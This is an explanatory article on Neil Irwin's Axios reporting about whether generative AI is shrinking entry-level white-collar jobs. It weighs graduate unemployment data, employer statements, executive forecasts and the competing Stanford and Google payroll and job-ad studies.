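# Neil Irwin's Axios coverage of AI and entry-level white-collar employment

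## Irwin's reporting and the 2025 dispute over graduate hiring

Neil Irwin is chief economic correspondent of Axios, a U.S. digital news company, and lead author of its economics newsletter, Axios Macro. Since 2025 he has reported on whether generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text and computer code) is reducing the number of entry-level white-collar jobs available to young people. These are the professional or office jobs that college graduates usually take first. Few economists deny that recent graduates have had trouble finding them, but they disagree about the cause, partly because several other possible causes, such as higher interest rates, pandemic-era hiring and remote work, began affecting the labor market within a few years of AI.

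### Irwin and Axios Macro

Irwin covered central banking and financial crises before he wrote about AI and entry-level jobs. According to the Cato Institute's *Neil Irwin* page, he spent 13 years at The Washington Post as a reporter and columnist and led the paper's coverage of the global financial crisis. He then covered economics for The New York Times from 2014 to 2021 and helped start The Upshot, its site for analytical journalism. The Economic Strategy Group's *Neil Irwin* page lists two books by him, *The Alchemists*, about three central bankers and the crisis, and *How to Win in a Winner-Take-All World*, a guide to careers in the modern economy.

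Axios built its Axios Macro newsletter largely around Irwin. In Digiday's *A Q&A with Axios' Sara Kehaulani Goo on bundling newsletters*, Goo, then editor-in-chief, said the company had hired Irwin from the Times and wanted a regular place for his analysis. She described a lunchtime email, much shorter than Axios's two market newsletters, that would give readers some perspective on economic policy. Irwin writes it with Courtenay Brown, an economics reporter who also covers central banks and financial markets, according to Axios's *Courtenay Brown* page. The October 23, 2026, issue, *Robot economists' rise*, carries both their names, and two editors also worked on it, so a judgment in the newsletter is not necessarily Irwin's.

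That issue is 1,136 words long, a four-and-a-half-minute read by Axios's estimate. Its items are made up of one- or two-sentence bullets introduced by stock labels such as "Yes, but" and "The bottom line". Irwin's separate stories for the website are shorter, listed at one or two minutes each on his Axios author page.

An item of that size has room for a finding, a few numbers and a caveat, but seldom for an explanation of the method. On June 2, 2026, Axios Macro (2026) led with two new papers on remote work and young workers. It reported the main estimate, that remote work accounts for roughly 64% of a rise in youth unemployment, and said that this held up after the economists allowed for AI. It did not explain how the economists separated the effects of remote work and AI, though the whole claim depends on that step.

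The emphasis also shifts with the newest research. In June the lead item put remote work first and treated AI as a second blow that might come later. In November, Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covered a report on a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It put "AI may be to blame" in the opening lines, with interest rates and pandemic hiring in a "Reality check" further down. This shift doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. A single issue is weak evidence of what Irwin thinks, and readers have to infer his position from several.

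### Graduate unemployment since 2025

The figures behind the dispute come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which publishes unemployment rates every quarter for recent graduates, defined as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, in a series going back to 1990. In March 2025 their rate was 5.8%, up from 4.6% a year earlier and the highest in four years, according to BigDATAwire's *How AI Is Impacting the Job Market for College Grads* (2025). The national rate was 4%, according to Newser's *Gen Z Job-Seekers Have Big New Problem*, and Fox Business' *Recent graduates facing 'deteriorated' labor market* put the rate for college graduates of all ages at 2.7%.

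Recent graduates typically had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole through the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Conversable Economist's *the job market for recent college graduates* (2026). In *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, Olson (2026) used a twelve-month average of the gap to date the reversal of this pattern to early 2019, before the pandemic and more than three years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI therefore cannot have started the reversal, but it could have made it worse, since Olson also found that by mid-2026 the gap was the widest on record.

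The rate has stayed within a fairly narrow range since then. It averaged 5.3% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 5.7% in the fourth. In June 2026 it was 5.7%, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to Gaines's NPR report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) that the rate fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. The rate for all workers was 4.2% in September, according to Marketplace's *What the low-hire, low-fire economy looks like for a new grad* (2026). The gap is now about one percentage point, down from 1.8 in March 2025, though this compares a quarterly average with a single month.

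Some of the improvement may be less welcome than it looks. Underemployment, the New York Fed's term for graduates working in jobs that typically don't require a degree, edged up to 42.5% in the same quarter. A graduate who gives up on consulting and takes a job in a shop leaves the unemployment count and joins this one. (The bank cautions that such jobs are not always badly paid, and that some people move on from them.)

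Neither figure includes people who say they want a job but fall outside the official definition of unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, counted this group, which added nearly two percentage points to the recent-graduate unemployment rate. Even on this wider measure, they found no statistically significant rise in summer 2026, although they had identified 2026 as perhaps the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be detectable.

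### The Oxford Economics report

The numbers were still climbing in spring 2025. On May 29, Axios published *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work*, which covered an analysis by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics that offered an explanation. No byline connects the article to Irwin, so this report attributes it to Axios rather than to him. Axios presented the analysis as hard evidence for what had until then been anecdotes and warnings, such as the prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The Week's *College grads are seeking their first jobs. Is AI in the way?* also discussed Amodei's prediction.

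Matthew Martin, the economist who wrote the analysis, used a three-month average of federal data and found that unemployment among recent graduates was close to 6% in April, compared with just above 4% for the whole workforce. He told Axios this was "some of the first evidence" that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs. His explanation was that AI makes experienced workers more productive, so they no longer need as many juniors.

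The firm's own summary was more cautious than the headline. Oxford Economics' *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributes the rise in graduate unemployment mainly to a structural shift in technology companies' hiring at a time when the supply of graduates was growing strongly, and partly to a return to normal after the post-pandemic surge. Last, it cites "signs" that AI is displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. The Axios headline made this third and most tentative point the main finding, although the article's first sentence said only that AI "may be playing a role".

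The data could not have supported much more than that, because unemployment statistics record who is out of work but not whether an employer used AI instead. Axios also pointed out that the unemployment gap between young people with and without degrees had shrunk from more than 8 points after the 2008 crisis to about 1.6. But the earlier gap was so wide because a recession had destroyed construction and other non-college jobs, so a narrow gap outside a recession is little evidence of anything.

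CBS News reported another finding from the analysis, that recent graduates made up 5% of the labor force but accounted for 12% of the rise in national unemployment since mid-2023. The remaining 88% of the rise came from other people, most of whom had never been candidates for junior analyst jobs.

The report had an outsized influence on later coverage. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an article in an Indiana University publication, Waldron traced most of the stories about a graduate jobs crisis to the report and to the New York Fed's April 2025 figures. The two sources interpreted much the same unemployment data.

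### Few layoffs and little hiring

Axios' *It's (still) a no-hire/no-fire job market* (2025), published on July 1, pointed to another "likely factor" in graduate unemployment, the simultaneous fall in layoffs and hiring. It reported that layoffs had fallen by 188,000 in May, to a rate barely above its multidecade low, while the number of people starting new jobs had fallen by 112,000.

Economists now usually speak of a low-hire, low-fire labor market, where layoffs are few but hiring is slow. If an accounting firm keeps all its accountants but stops recruiting, for example, its staff are unaffected, but a graduate it would have hired stays unemployed. The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) reports that monthly hires fell from 4.1% of all employees in early 2023 to 3.3% in December 2025, not far above the record low of 2.8% in June 2009, at the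 bottom of the Great Recession. Layoffs in December 2025 were just 1.1%.

The pattern continued into autumn 2026. Hartman (2026) reported in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off* that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for four weeks, the longest such stretch since 1969, while employers had added only 29,000 jobs in September.

People without a job depend on new openings more than people who already have one. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) reports that the share of graduates newly entering the labor market who have work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, while the share of 25- to 64-year-olds in work has hardly changed. The post concludes that the business cycle is still the main cause.

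The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series supports that view by comparing industries. Hiring slowed in almost every industry between 2023 and 2026, but it slowed less in those where young graduates are more likely to work. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. This is decent evidence against a large AI effect, but the hiring data don't record workers' ages, so they would show no change if a company replaced its junior recruits with senior ones.

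By late summer 2025, some prominent figures were arguing against blaming AI for weak graduate hiring. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top economist Brad DeLong to recent college grads*, reported that the Berkeley economist advised graduates to blame a sputtering economy. In September, Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Top economists and Jerome Powell agree*, reported that economists and central bankers, including Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held a similar view.

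However, "low-hire, low-fire" describes what employers are doing but not why. If AI let a firm get by without its usual intake of graduates, the firm would hire fewer people and lay nobody off, as it would under high interest rates. Irwin and Brown made this point in November 2026, writing that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

### The competing explanations

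Five causes recur in the coverage and the research:

- AI now does some of the routine, textbook-based work that companies used to give to beginners, so they need fewer of them.
- Higher interest rates make it more expensive to expand, and companies that are not expanding open fewer junior positions.
- Overhiring in 2021 and 2022 left companies with more staff than they later needed, and they have been shrinking back by not recruiting.
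- Remote work makes it harder to train and mentor newcomers, so managers prefer people who already know the job.
- A general slowdown, with uncertainty over tariffs and government policy, leads employers to put off commitments they might have to reverse.

Some of these explanations overlap. Axios AM, the company's morning newsletter, argued in 2026 that uncertainty was the leading cause of the freeze, and included AI in that uncertainty. When AI executives warn that their products will soon do entry-level work, an employer has a reason to pause hiring before the products can do that work. It is unclear whether to attribute such a pause to AI or to uncertainty.

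Economists at the New York Fed estimated in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that remote work explains 64% of the recent increase in unemployment among young graduates. They relied partly on timing, as did the Harvard economist David Deming, who told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

### AI exposure and relative decline

To separate AI's effect from other causes, economists mostly compare occupations, usually by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is used for. Software developers score high because AI can write and check code, while home health aides score low because AI cannot help a patient out of bed.

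A high score describes tasks and can be calculated without employment data, so it does not show that anyone lost a job. A bookkeeper who hands a third of her work to software may lose her job, but she may equally take on more clients, or charge less and attract enough business to need an assistant.

Evidence from companies that buy a lot of AI is a better guide, and so far it runs against simple replacement. The Chicago economist Anders Humlum pointed Gaines to a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. AI may not have caused this growth, because a growing company has more money for software and more reason to recruit. But if exposure amounted to replacement, junior jobs should have disappeared first at these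 firms.

Much of the work that AI can do can also be done from home. In the British-based research that Axios Macro covered in June 2026, the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once the economists accounted for remote work. A companion post in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series reports that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are considerably less likely to hold exposed jobs.

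Many results in this field are relative employment declines, which measure the fall in one group's employment against a comparison group rather than against its own earlier level. The best-known example is a Stanford University estimate of 16% for young workers in exposed jobs. Darling (2026), in *The Tinder-ization of the job market*, showed that a number like that could result from very different changes in employment. Exposed employers might have cut their payrolls by 8% while the others grew by 8%, or they might have cut nobody while the others grew by 16%.

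## Forecasts, layoffs and what employers say

Comparing occupations takes large datasets and a fair amount of statistics. Much of the news coverage has relied instead on what executives predict and what companies say about their own staff, which is more direct evidence.

### Amodei's forecast and later statements

Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction in May 2025, when he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He was speaking to Axios co-founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who published the interview in their regular column, *Behind the Curtain*. Irwin did not write it, though readers could easily think he did because some later articles credit the forecast only to "Axios".

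The forecast's unemployment figure is bolder than its figure for entry-level job losses. For the rate to rise from about 4% to 10%, roughly 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work. That is close to a third of the 34 million jobs, junior and senior, that Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) counted in finance, information, and professional and business services. Losing half of the entry-level jobs could hardly raise unemployment that much on its own, so the forecast also implies heavy losses among experienced staff or in non-office jobs.

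VandeHei and Allen expected companies to stop opening new positions first, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and finally replace existing staff with agents, AI programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. They wrote that executives were already holding back job listings while working out whether AI could do the work. They also disclosed that before approving a job, Axios itself asked managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing it.

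Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI takes over 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and get far more done. By June he was again suggesting that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. On November 25, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported that the warning covered "the next five years". Counted from the original interview, the five years end in May 2030, but restarting the count with each retelling would make the forecast impossible to disprove.

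Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He had found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Anthropic's customers automate with its AI, Claude, than among people in less exposed jobs. The comparison omits graduates who have never had a job, because federal statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, since McCrory's prediction only extends to mid-2027. In September, Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) led with a loss of that size within four years.

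Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, has been more optimistic throughout. The 2025 column contrasted him with Amodei, using a passage from an Altman essay about how prosperous the present would look to a lamplighter. In February 2026 he told an Indian broadcaster that people would find new kinds of jobs, but that he expected AI's real impact on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years. By the spring both men sounded less apocalyptic, according to Washington Monthly, whose writer speculated that this was partly because of planned public share sales. Both men run companies that sell the technology, and a forecast of mass replacement is also a claim about how good their products are.

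### Irwin's October 2025 report on layoffs

Irwin turned to layoffs in late October 2025. Amazon had announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that week, UPS had disclosed 48,000 through buyouts and layoffs, and Paramount Skydance had begun its layoffs with 1,000 jobs. In Axios' *The job market may be at a tipping point* (2025), he warned that the long period of slow hiring and few layoffs could be starting to end. There were 0.98 openings for every unemployed person in August, compared with more than 2 in March 2022 and 1.2 before the pandemic. With so few openings, even a modest rise in layoffs would leave people struggling to find new jobs.

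Irwin attributed the layoffs to a change in corporate psychology. Companies that had struggled to hire in 2021 kept their workers, including some they didn't strictly need. By 2025 the memory of that shortage was fading, and profitable companies were cutting jobs. Beth Galetti, an Amazon senior vice president, wrote that the company needed "fewer layers and more ownership" to move quickly. Irwin concluded that the main risk to workers was that companies wanted to be as lean as possible before AI's opportunities arrived, rather than that AI could already fully replace them.

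This claim is subtler than Amodei's and harder to test. Companies that cut staff because they expect AI to be useful may be wrong, so the cuts reveal little about what AI can do. In a "Reality check", Irwin also noted that companies had announced much larger reductions in late 2022 and 2023, and that unemployment had risen by only about half a percentage point before leveling off.

Axios's morning newsletter ran a summary of Irwin's article directly beneath *How a job apocalypse unfolds* (VandeHei and Allen, 2025). Working from the same Amazon announcement, VandeHei and Allen wrote that almost every company was planning to operate with a much smaller human workforce, while Irwin thought the layoffs might turn out to be isolated.

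At first, layoff data supported the alarm. Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025) reported that employers had announced 153,074 layoffs that October, the most for the month since 2003, according to the staffing firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Over the following year, however, Irwin's caveat proved more accurate than his headline. CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* reported that announced cuts had dropped to their lowest in two years by July 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits were exceptionally low that autumn.

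### Why companies name AI

Challenger also tallies the reasons employers give for layoffs. In October 2025, cost-cutting accounted for about a third of announced layoffs and AI for another 20%. But over the first eleven months of 2025, AI accounted for only 4.5% of reported cuts, according to Fortune (2026), while companies blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000. In May 2026, when employers announced 97,006 cuts, AI was the most-cited reason for the third month in a row (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*).

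It is hard to take companies' word for why they cut jobs, and this increase is rapid and worrying only if the reasons they give are true. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, for example, told staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce. He later attributed that October's layoffs to "culture" and to layers of management built up over years of rapid growth. The company announced 16,000 more cuts in January 2026 and expected its capital spending to exceed $200 billion that year, much of it for AI data centers, according to Fortune (2026). A job cut to help pay for a data center is in a sense lost because of AI, even though software hasn't taken over the work.

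Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made regardless. Sam Altman acknowledged in February 2026 that some companies do this, though he added that some displacement was real (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). Companies have a motive, since investors may reward them for adopting new technology but won't reward them for overhiring in 2021. Oxford Economics, whose 2025 analysis had helped to spread the idea that AI was hurting graduates, suspected that some firms were presenting past overhiring as good news. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, thought blaming AI also spared chief executives from explaining to investors how badly they had coped with tariffs and falling immigration.

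Companies have the opposite incentive when it comes to hiring. VandeHei and Allen wrote in 2025 that few executives wanted to admit publicly that they made managers justify hiring a person instead of using AI. Public statements may therefore exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and understate its role in decisions not to hire, which matter most to graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that human resources executives saw AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

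Surveys avoid some of this, because executives answering a researcher are not trying to protect a share price. In a February 2026 study of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*).

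In a Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers, 46% of employers already using AI said it had increased their entry-level hiring over the past year, and 13% said it had reduced it. These are percentages of employers, not jobs, so a bank that drops a thousand trainees carries the same weight as a small agency that takes on two. About four in ten executives also said AI had removed routine tasks from junior roles, and a similar share said it had added work requiring analysis and judgment. Some entry-level jobs may therefore now require experience that graduates don't have.

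### The January 2026 question and the Beige Book

At the start of 2026, Irwin asked whether the alarms about AI and jobs would "start to ring true". The question came first in Axios' *The 5 economic themes we're watching in 2026*, which RealClearMarkets' *Neil Irwin Author Archive* lists under his name. He judged from much of the evidence that AI played a marginal part in the 2025 slowdown, and wrote that some economists and White House officials expected wider use of AI to help the labor market, at least in the short term. He also noted that AI spending had supported economic growth in 2025. That spending helped sustain overall demand for workers, even as AI threatened demand for some of them.

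The Federal Reserve's Beige Book offered a partial answer later that month. The Fed publishes this report eight times a year, based on what businesses and other contacts tell its 12 regional banks. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* covered the January edition alongside a paper by two Google economists that attributed the slump to interest rates. A staffing firm in the Boston district said some larger companies had made selective layoffs, but AI was not a factor. An IT services firm, however, had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead". In the Cleveland district, employers required approval before filling empty positions and used technology to limit hiring. The New York district reported weaker demand for marketing professionals, partly because of AI, while businesses in the Philadelphia district saw only a minor effect on staffing.

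Hiring pauses of this kind affect newcomers almost entirely. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, ten leave each year, and it normally replaces them with ten graduates. If it leaves those positions empty for a year, it shrinks by 10% without dismissing anyone, but its graduate hiring falls by 100%. If the remaining analysts see few openings elsewhere, fewer of them will quit, so the firm will have fewer positions to fill even when it starts hiring again. The firm also loses little by waiting. If AI disappoints, the firm can recruit next year's graduates, but this year's will have lost a year of experience.

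The Beige Book can pick up such decisions before official statistics do, and an employer's account of pausing a hiring plan is better evidence than a forecast. But the contacts are anonymous and not a random sample, and nobody counts the jobs involved. Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* that the October 2026 edition described such effects in five of the 12 districts. That suggests the effect is spreading, but the number of districts doesn't show whether thousands or hundreds of thousands of jobs are affected. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported that the employment figures published in September showed no surge in losses from AI.

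### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published a 7,000-word essay written as if from June 2028. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the opening, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduced. The social media post that launched the essay got 19 million views in a day, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's fall in share prices. Irwin covered it in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*.

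The scenario works as a loop:

1. AI improves, and companies use it to replace white-collar staff because it costs less.
2. The people who lose their jobs, many of them well paid, spend less, and some can't repay their mortgages.
3. Companies that sold to them lose revenue.
4. To protect their profits, these companies buy more AI and dismiss more staff, which starts the loop again.

Along the way, share prices fall by 38% and the trouble spreads to lenders. The essay describes "a feedback loop with no natural brake". That phrase headed the summary of Irwin's article below VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's biggest threats*. In the essay's scenario, companies buy new technology because they are short of money, whereas in an ordinary downturn they tend to put off such purchases.

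Irwin questioned several of the assumptions. Companies might not be able to cut staff as fast as the scenario requires, and the government would probably respond aggressively to a sharp rise in unemployment, which would act as a brake. He also left open whether AI would put professionals out of work or make them more productive and better paid, and how much income would move from workers to owners of capital. The loop depends on that last point, because the money a company saves on wages goes to other people, perhaps to shareholders or to customers through lower prices, and total spending falls only if they spend less of it than the workers would have. He ended with Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, whose default assumption was that AI would not differ fundamentally from earlier shocks. The trading firm Citadel Securities was blunter and said the essay ignored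 macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The evidence from employers also fits the scenario poorly. The loop starts when people with mortgages lose their salaries, but companies mostly describe jobs they have not filled. A graduate who can't find work spends less than she would have, but she has no mortgage to default on. Slow hiring would reduce spending far more gradually than mass layoffs, leaving more time to respond.

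### Irwin's reporting in late 2026

In October 2026, Irwin reported an employer's view from within economics in *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told him that if he had to choose today between 20 junior and senior economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Three days later, in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), Irwin collected responses from people who had worked in economic policy.

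Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, regretted choosing such a provocative example but went further, arguing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 or so did when he ran it. He treated whether AI should replace the others as a separate question, partly because young economists learn by doing that work. Furman knows the jobs well, so his estimate is better informed than most predictions, but it is still a thought experiment, and nobody lost a position because of it.

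Irwin and Brown's November article on missing white-collar jobs added some evidence of what employers do. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. This fits the accounts of paused hiring. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so if these industries hired unusually many juniors then, some of the decline may only be a return to normal.

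## Studies that compare workers by age and AI exposure

Payroll records let researchers count jobs, which they can't do from employers' accounts of paused hiring. Since 2025, economists have used these records to compare young people in AI-exposed jobs with young people in other jobs and with older colleagues in the same jobs. The best-known comparison finds an employment gap that is still growing, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

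### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. The three Stanford economists tracked a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The federal survey used to calculate the unemployment rate covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, so it includes few 23-year-old programmers.

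"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracks employment in each group by age. Among software developers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen nearly 20% by September 2025 from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had grown. This is evidence against a simple collapse in demand for software, which would have hurt developers of every age. It is weaker evidence against a general hiring slowdown, because a slowdown from any cause would shut out young developers while older ones kept their jobs.

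Another difficulty is that exposed young people may work for firms in trouble. If rising interest rates hurt banks, and banks employ many young analysts, those analysts will do badly for reasons unrelated to AI. The economists therefore compared more and less exposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month. This comparison shows no difference if a bank cuts its junior analysts and its junior security guards by 10% each, but it does if the bank cuts only the analysts. It would also show a difference if the bank cut analysts because it had hired too many of them.

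### From 13% to 19%

The headline estimate has risen with each version of the study, but the latest version measures something different.

| Version | Data up to | Relative decline, ages 22 to 25 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression with controls for shocks to each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression with controls for shocks to each firm |
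| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of the two most exposed groups with the other three, no controls |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

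For every 1,000 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, about 890 did in 2026. If the 19% were a simple decline, the number would be 810. Growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment of this age group at the firms fell by 1.9%.

The simpler method already showed a 15% gap in July 2025, so, measured the same way, the gap grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months. The economists said they now preferred a figure that required no modeling choices. They had also improved how they matched job titles to occupations, and found that such changes affected the estimates with firm controls more than the raw comparison. Those estimates still point to a decline, though with varying precision.

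Axios' *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* reported that young people's employment in affected jobs "has dropped by 16%". That figure was a relative estimate, and the actual fall in the two most exposed groups by September 2025 was 6%. Axios called the effect "real and measurable", and its headline presented the cause as fact. Erik Brynjolfsson encouraged this reading by telling Axios that AI did appear to be behind the changes, though he added that nobody could know for sure.

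### What the Stanford economists concede

By August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen were more cautious. They called their findings descriptive and said they had not estimated how much of the employment gap for young workers AI had caused. In a plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they wrote that they did not consider any single study, including their own, definitive.

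Education is the most serious complication. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In a second sample, of firms with records since 2021, the same control shrank the difference from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically significant. AI is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach, so this control may remove some of AI's real effect. But it may instead remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

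Relative employment in the exposed occupations was also changing before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only undid the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 came afterward and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two sources comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two figures are close, at 23 and 21 points. The national survey therefore supports the Stanford result fairly well for the office jobs that Irwin writes about.

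Two further findings fit an AI explanation. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more young people left them. It was also widest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's AI, Claude, to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, young people's employment showed no such decline in the main data, though the pattern was less clear with later data on Claude's use.

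### The case for interest rates

In January 2026 Axios prominently covered a rival explanation, with a headline that put more blame on the Federal Reserve than on AI. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) had examined more than 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

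They also doubted that companies could have moved so fast. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August. Cautious employers would have had to trust an unreliable chatbot, redesign work around it and cut hiring within about six months.

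Their explanation for why the young suffered most does not depend on AI. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because people who age in replace those who age out. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages therefore looks as if it targeted young workers.

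This explains the age pattern well, but not why hiring fell further in exposed jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet use interest rates to explain that difference. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, but fewer than 2% in the least exposed, work in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and would benefit if people believed it was not taking jobs from graduates. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab, but its stake in the answer is less obvious. A Brookings review reported that another team had found a similar pattern in the timing. The review also judged claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

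The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used data from a 2020 study of interest rates and occupations that the Google economists had also cited, and found that the jobs most exposed to AI tended to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They also found that young people in the most exposed jobs had fallen behind in both the more and the less rate-sensitive halves of the labor market. The data on rates predate 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

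They conceded part of the argument about timing. With controls for each firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accepted that factors other than AI had probably caused at least part of the earlier fall, in the months when Iscenko and Curto Millet had found an AI effect implausible. AI is a more credible cause of the later decline, because employers had by then had more than a year to try it. The gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall, so rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation.

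Axios accepted the Google economists' account of the slump, calling it "a more routine macroeconomic story". It then warned that their analysis covered only the past and did not show how many jobs AI might replace later. That was a fair reading in January, before the Stanford reply. Axios identified the economists as Google employees but did not mention the company's interest in the question.

### The Yale measure of occupational mix

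The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much larger effect by measuring the occupational mix, the share of all workers employed in each occupation. If an economy of 100 workers has 50 in offices, 30 in hospitals and 20 in construction, and a year later has 46, 32 and 22, the mix has shifted by four percentage points, because offices lost four points and the other two gained two each. The mix would not change if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, even though ten people would be out of work.

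In October 2025 the researchers reported on the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than it did after office computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT, they wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had hardly moved. The researchers' update of October 14, 2026, again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

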